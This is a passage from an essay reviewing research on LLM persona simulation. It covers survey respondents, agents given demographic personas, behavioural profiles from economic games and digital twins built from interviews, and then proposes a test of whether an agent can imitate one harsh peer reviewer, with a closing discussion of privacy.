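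Giving a model facts about real people does not guarantee an improvement either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models up to eight demographic facts about each American respondent to the World Values Survey. Across more than 70,000 answers, the facts did not clearly improve overall accuracy. Accuracy barely changed on most questions but fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups, which an overall average could easily hide. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) presents a newer method for producing varied respondents but still cautions against replacing real surveys, especially for groups underrepresented in training data.

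### When the persona should not matter

A demographic persona can also change how well an agent works. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) tested three models with 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The agents did tasks unrelated to these traits, such as playing a card game, planning household chores and querying a database.

The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2% with no persona and 45.0% with the persona of a person from Africa. Scores on database and operating-system tasks usually changed by only a few percentage points, and some personas improved performance.

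Cao and colleagues attribute the drops to the personas, but their baseline left out the whole opening exchange in which the persona was assigned. Testing a neutral persona would have shown how much of the loss came from the exchange itself. This matters in the card game, where nearly every race or origin persona lowered the score. But the exchange cannot explain differences between personas, because they all shared it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.0% as a White person, 32 points more than as a person from Africa.

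It is less clear whether stereotypes caused these differences. In the card game, the "White" persona was the best of the six race and origin personas for DeepSeek-V3 and the worst for Qwen3, which is odd if both models had learned the same stereotype from similar text. Cao and colleagues also see a stereotype in GPT-4o-mini's household planning, where the male persona did worse than the female one. The published scores move in steps of two points, which suggests there were 50 tasks. The male persona therefore probably completed about 23 and the female one about 28. The non-binary persona did best, which no familiar stereotype about housework predicts.

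In simulated review, adding a nationality or job to make a critic more lifelike may change how well the agent reads the paper. A researcher would then mistake a side effect of the prompt for a trait of critics with that nationality or job.

### What stereotypes get right

Defenders of personas can fairly reply that many generalisations are true. Party membership predicts votes, and senior referees were harsher at the journal that Casnici et al. studied. A model that avoided every stereotype would give all groups the same answers, which would make it less accurate.

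How much a persona can add depends on how well its description predicts real people's answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated this using *R²*, the share of the variation in people's answers that a set of facts accounts for. In ten collections of human judgements, such as how toxic or polite a message is, facts about the person accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. For presidential votes in 2012, where the facts included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, the figure was 71.9%.

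Putting these facts in a prompt produced small but real gains. Across six models, the average error on one set of toxicity ratings fell by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, though other measures on the same ratings did not improve. Personas helped most where people disagreed often but only slightly, because moving a prediction from 3 to 4 could then be enough to correct it.

Hu and Collier then used 21 survey questions, and personal facts predicted the answers to some much better than others. Without seeing any of the human answers as examples, one of the best models captured about 81% of the variation that a statistical model fitted to those answers could explain. But when the facts explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often did not use them.

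A high *R²* does not rule out caricature, because Hu and Collier calculate it by fitting a line from the model's predictions to the human answers, which corrects for predictions that are too extreme. In the earlier example, a model that put Republicans at 6 and Democrats at 2 would get the same *R²* as one that put them correctly at 5 and 3. Researchers who want to use the predicted scores directly also have to check the size of the gap between groups.

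Reviewers' scores appear closer to the toxicity ratings than to the votes. At NeurIPS 2014, differences in reviewers' overall severity accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, so even a persona that described each reviewer's severity perfectly could explain no more than that. Another 45.5% came from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers, which a label such as critic or optimist does not supply.

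## Personas built from records of real behaviour

Instead of inventing a type, researchers can build a persona from records of what a person did, such as past reviews, choices in an experiment or answers in an interview. These records might help to predict a reviewer's particular opinions, which a label such as "critic" leaves out.

Estimating a persona from records also weakens the circularity argument, because the persona would have come out differently if the person had behaved differently. The agent's obedience to the persona is therefore not much of a problem. The important test is whether the agent also matches behaviour that the researchers held back when they built the persona.

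| Method | What goes in | How researchers make the persona | What they test it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer profile | One past review | A model rates the reviewer's traits | A conference's decisions |
| Behavioural profile | Records of play in experiments | A model scores selected features of behaviour | Other people playing under new rules |
| Interview or survey | A person's own answers | The answers go into the prompt | The same person's answers to other questions |
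| Generated life story | Demographic facts | A model writes many life stories, and software finds the closest match | Published experiments |
| Training on responses | Many people's answers | Training alters the model itself | People left out of the training |

### Reviewers reconstructed from one review

Bougie and Watanabe (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Reviews*, built simulated reviewers on GPT-4o-mini to predict which papers a conference would accept. Each persona has eight traits, including strictness, tone and open-mindedness. Blind review hides which reviews came from the same person, so they had to infer most of the traits from a single review. For strictness, a model compared that review with *N* reviews of other papers:

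*strictness = comparisons in which this review seems stricter ÷ N*

The model's input also included the other reviews of the same paper, which helps it distinguish a strict reviewer from a bad paper. Even so, one review is a poor guide to how strict a reviewer generally is. Suppose a reviewer scores a paper two points below three colleagues. If scores vary as they did at NeurIPS 2014, the best guess is that this reviewer will score the next paper only about a quarter of a point below average, because most of the gap came from opinions of that one paper.

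Bougie and Watanabe compared three ways of choosing personas, using 1,000 papers from each conference. The table gives balanced accuracy (the same as macro recall), then F1, which combines precision and recall for acceptances. Both are for the version that accepts papers above a fixed score.

| Personas | NeurIPS 2023 | ICLR 2022 | ICLR 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62% / 0.59 | 63% / 0.69 | 64% / 0.65 |
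| Set from past reviews | 68% / 0.62 | 71% / 0.67 | 70% / 0.69 |
| Chosen by optimisation | 70% / 0.63 | 74% / 0.69 | 74% / 0.70 |

Personas built from past reviews scored six to eight points higher in balanced accuracy than random ones, but the published margins are about ±5 points, and random personas had the better F1 at ICLR 2022. The real verdicts may also have leaked into the test. Bougie and Watanabe write that the historical setting "replicates the reviews collected in real-world datasets". If a persona was built from a review of the paper it was judging, its strictness would partly reflect the real verdict on that paper.

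The third method scored best, but that doesn't show that its personas resembled the real reviewers. A small neural network chose the personas, and Bougie and Watanabe trained it to "maximize the paper acceptance rate". Taken literally, that target rewards personas that accept papers. Even if they meant the accuracy of the predictions, the network could choose any persona that improved accuracy, whether or not anyone similar had reviewed the paper. For example, if the underlying model rates weak papers too highly, a strict persona will improve the verdicts even when the real reviewers were lenient.

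Bougie and Watanabe also did not test whether each historical persona could predict its own reviewer's other scores, which is the test that would matter most here. They had only one review per person, so there were no other scores to predict. They checked the panel's verdicts on papers instead.

### Choosing what to record

Economic experiments leave better records, because the same participant often makes many decisions. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of game, each played under widely varying rules. In public-goods games, players decide how much money to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. In bargaining games, three players trade chips without knowing what the chips are worth to the others. In the 11–20 game, two players each request an amount in that range and receive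 it, with a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other.

Na and colleagues built their profiles in four steps:

1. They drew up candidate features of behaviour from earlier research, 57 across the three games, and defined what a score of 0, 5 or 10 meant for each.
2. A model read the participants' records and scored each feature, but only where it could cite direct evidence. A profile might record that a player gave 20, 20 and 18, then 4 after two others gave nothing.
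3. Agents played the games with one feature in their prompts. Na and colleagues kept the feature that brought the results closest to those of real players, then added more for as long as each addition improved every comparison.
4. They fixed the choice and tested it against new participants playing under new rules.

The test compares whole distributions of outcomes, using the average distance by which the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the human ones:

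*score = 100 × (reference distance − simulation's distance) ÷ (reference distance − human distance)*

The reference is an uninformed simulation, such as random choices, and the human distance is the typical distance between two samples of real players. A score of 0 therefore means that a simulation is no better than the reference, and 100 means that it matches real players as well as another group of people would.

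| In the agents' prompts | Public goods | Bargaining | 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One selected feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two selected features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Every feature the record supports | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

One well-chosen feature did at least as well as a full profile, and clearly better in bargaining. In the public-goods games, that feature was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. The agent is following the description it was given, but the scores came from real players, and the test used different people.

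True information about a player could also make a simulation worse. In the public-goods game, telling agents how readily a player made promises about future contributions gave worse results than no profile, in both the first experiments and the new ones. Overall, the features ranked similarly by usefulness in the two stages, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.89. Earlier experiments are therefore a decent guide to what belongs in a profile, and a better one than a researcher's sense of what sounds relevant.

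Profiles transferred much better to new rules than to new games. Profiles from the bargaining and public-goods games improved the 11–20 simulation, but the 11–20 profile scored −68.0 in the public-goods games, far worse than no profile. The selected features also changed when Na and colleagues used other models, so a useful feature may not be a stable trait of the players.

The study predicts the behaviour of populations rather than individuals. Its result for the 11–20 game is weaker still, because the table pools requests across designs that share a bonus rule. When Na and colleagues compared requests under each exact set of payoffs, agents without profiles did better. The agents with profiles had matched how often people make each request overall, but not which payoffs lead them to make it. A simulated panel could similarly give the right number of 3s and 8s overall but give them to the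 wrong papers.

### Interviews and digital twins

To test an agent against a particular person, researchers need that person's answers to questions the agent has not seen. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected such answers from 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life story and views. Participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The study's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, which receives a participant's records in its prompt and imitates that person. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with one another.

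| What the agent has | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey, specially trained model | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
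| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always giving the most common answer would match 59.3% of the survey answers, so the demographic personas added almost nothing. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between those personas and the participants' own consistency. Much less than two hours of interviewing may be enough, since agents given a random fifth of each interview still matched 67.1%.

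In the games, by contrast, the prompted agents did not clearly beat the error of 0.28 that comes from predicting the average choice for everybody, however much self-description they were given. They still played more like rational earners than people do. For building reviewer personas, reviewers' past scores are therefore likely to be a better source than their own accounts of how they review.

The specially trained model is Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' records and their answers to the test questions. Training raised its survey accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, but with only demographic facts it reached 62.2%, so its accuracy still depended heavily on the personal records. Its low error in the games is misleading, because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Decision trees fitted to other participants' survey answers, a much simpler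 statistical method, reached 72.6% accuracy, as good as the best prompted agent. Both methods need other people's answers to the target question, which a researcher asking something new will not have.

A second large evaluation is less encouraging. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the answers of over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, for building digital twins of them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, brought back 1,784 of these people for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and gave the twins the same questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

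| Twin's prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than twins built from a few demographic facts, but they were better at ranking people. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. If two people answer 2 and 4, twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point. So are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

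The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. The twins showed a strong default effect (a preference for the preselected option) in a classic experiment but none in a new version. Similarly, Bose's agents conformed only when the prompt named Asch's study.

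How closely the record relates to the question seems to matter more than the choice of model in explaining why the two evaluations disagree. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about matters such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, on which a personality test offers less help. Ten reviews of machine-learning papers should likewise be far more useful for predicting an eleventh than for predicting how the reviewer votes. The two evaluations did use different models, but that is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1 and got no better results from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. They got worse results from Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour.

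### Models without the Assistant

All the prompted agents discussed so far run on models that were post-trained to act as the Assistant. Another group of researchers instead uses pretrained models, which only continue text and have no default character.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, had pretrained models answer life-story questions to produce long first-person backstories. They then matched each participant in four earlier experiments to the backstory with the closest demographic profile. The models invented the life stories, so only the demographic facts describe the participants. Agents given these backstories split money with a stranger or entrusted money to one, and Moon and colleagues measured how much more the agents gave to members of their own party.

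In people, this gap ranged from 0.65 to 2.46 on the games' money scale. The published errors in reproducing it average 0.12 to 0.22 for the backstory agents, depending on the model, and 0.41 to 0.54 for the best short demographic description for each model. This is a large improvement, but the backstory method also reminds agents of their identity and group membership, and the experiments measure the effect of that membership. In one replication with Mistral Small, the gap was 0.33 without either the reminders or the date of the study and 0.72 with both, compared with 0.67 in people. Moon and colleagues also compared the methods on the experiments they wanted to reproduce and held none back for a separate test.

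They then used the agents to investigate why a 2019 study had found a larger partisan gap than one from 2014. In the simulation, the change in the wording of the instructions widened the gap by 1.18, while the five years between the studies widened it by only 0.40. The original researchers had suspected rising partisanship. An experiment that gave people both sets of instructions in the same year could settle this at little cost.

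Samples of a person's real writing can replace an invented backstory. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of a real conversation and had them write the person's next turn, in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. In a travel-planning task, people mentioned an average of 0.9 assigned preferences per turn, and pretrained models mentioned 0.9 to 1.2. Post-trained models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6, often listing them before being asked.

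Pretrained models wander off the subject more easily, so Kang and colleagues also built a *tandem model*, in which a pretrained model writes several candidate turns and a model with post-training picks one without changing it. This kept nearly all the variety and gave the best results overall. The approach is attractive for simulated reviewers because a model that continues from ten real reviews by a careless person never has to interpret the word "careless", with the complaints that authors have attached to it.

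A skimmer built from real reviews would still draw on knowledge that a real skimmer lacks. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of model have trouble suppressing what they have learned, which makes it hard for them to imitate people who know less or who use a wrong method. Pretrained models make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. One remedy under study is a supervising model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and sometimes blocks the answer. Until such a remedy works, the skimmer needs a limit on what it reads, as in the working-memory simulator for schoolchildren.

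### Testing a persona of one harsh reviewer

None of these studies tests whether an agent can stand in for a particular reviewer. A conference could test this by taking twenty reviews by one person, building a persona from the earlier ten, and using it to predict the later ten.

The first task is to estimate the severity offset. Suppose that in the first ten reviews, this reviewer scored papers 1.2 points below the average of three colleagues. Part of that gap is luck, and more so if the researchers chose the reviewer for being extreme. With the variances from NeurIPS 2014, the best estimate from *n* reviews is:

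*estimated offset = average gap × 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 1.77/n)*

The variance of offsets among reviewers is 0.24. Particular opinions and the colleagues' own offsets add a variance of 1.77 to a single gap. The multiplier is 0.12 after one review, 0.35 after four and 0.58 after ten, so the estimate for this reviewer is about 0.7 points.

The typical complaints come next. Suppose the reviewer asked for missing baselines in eight of the ten reviews, while colleagues reviewing the same papers did so four times in ten. That habit is distinctive, whereas a complaint that everybody makes would add nothing to the persona.

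The researchers then predict the other ten scores in five ways:

| Method | Prediction for a new paper |
|---|---|
| No-persona baseline | The model's score, corrected for its usual inflation |
| Statistical offset | The baseline's score minus 0.7 |
| Generic critic | The model's score when told to be a harsh critic |
| Persona from records | The model's score when given the ten past reviews |
| Wrong person's records | The model's score when given ten reviews by another harsh reviewer |

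The inflation correction comes from other papers and applies to every row. The new papers must be more recent than the model's training data, and the agent must not see any reviews of them.

The persona needs to predict better than the statistical offset, because otherwise a subtraction would have served as well. If it does, it has predicted something about which papers this reviewer dislikes, and so passes a version of the spread test that no archetype can pass. The comparison in the last row tests whether the gain comes from knowing this person rather than from seeing ten harsh reviews. Predictions of complaints need a similar baseline, such as one that gives every new paper an 80% chance of a request for baseline experiments. To beat it, the persona has to predict which papers will get that request.

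However, ten predictions are too few to draw a conclusion. Suppose the offset is 0.7 and the baseline otherwise measures every paper's quality exactly. Subtracting the offset would lower the typical error only from 1.33 points to 1.13, because the baseline still couldn't predict the reviewer's particular opinions of each paper. Over ten papers, the uncorrected baseline would look better by chance about one time in six. Detecting the improvement reliably would take around eighty held-out reviews, for example from eight equally harsh reviewers. A persona's advantage over the statistical offset may well be smaller than this improvement.

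Noise in people's own answers also limits how closely any persona can match them, a point *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes about digital twins. A reviewer's opinion of a paper, for example, reflects both lasting taste and their mood that day. Asking reviewers to rescore a few papers months later would show roughly how much of their opinion is lasting.

### Few reviews, changing people and privacy

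Few reviews are available from each person. Reviewers at ICLR 2026 wrote a little over four each, so collecting twenty from one reviewer would take about five seasons at that rate. H1 Connect has more per person, with an average of 19 signed ratings per expert. The same September 2026 paper on digital twins notes that its efficiency figures leave out the cost of collecting rich profiles. For a conference that already holds the reviews, the main work would be linking them safely.

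Reviewers and the conditions they work under change over five seasons. A doctoral student becomes a professor, the scoring scale is renumbered, and a reviewer who was strict with four papers may be hurried with eight. Splitting the reviews by date rather than at random makes the test harder and more realistic, because it includes these changes. If the offset from the first ten reviews predicts the next five much better than it predicts the last five, the persona is accurate only for a limited time.

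Privacy may be the harder obstacle. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations of real individuals from public archival interviews, so a researcher may not need someone's cooperation to imitate them. Park told Stanford HAI, in *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, that worries about co-opting people's likenesses are reasonable, and described guardrails against such uses. Even an accurate imitation of a reviewer could do damage, because authors could rehearse a paper against the likely reviewer's agent or use its most frequent complaints to work out who had rejected them. The ICLR leak led to threats within the same discussion period.

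Colleagues may recognise a reviewer from the style of ten reviews, even with the name removed. It would be safer for the conference to recruit consenting reviewers, link their records, run the agents itself and publish only the prediction errors for the group. However, reviewers who know they are careless are probably the least likely to consent, and researchers need real records most for the skimmer persona.
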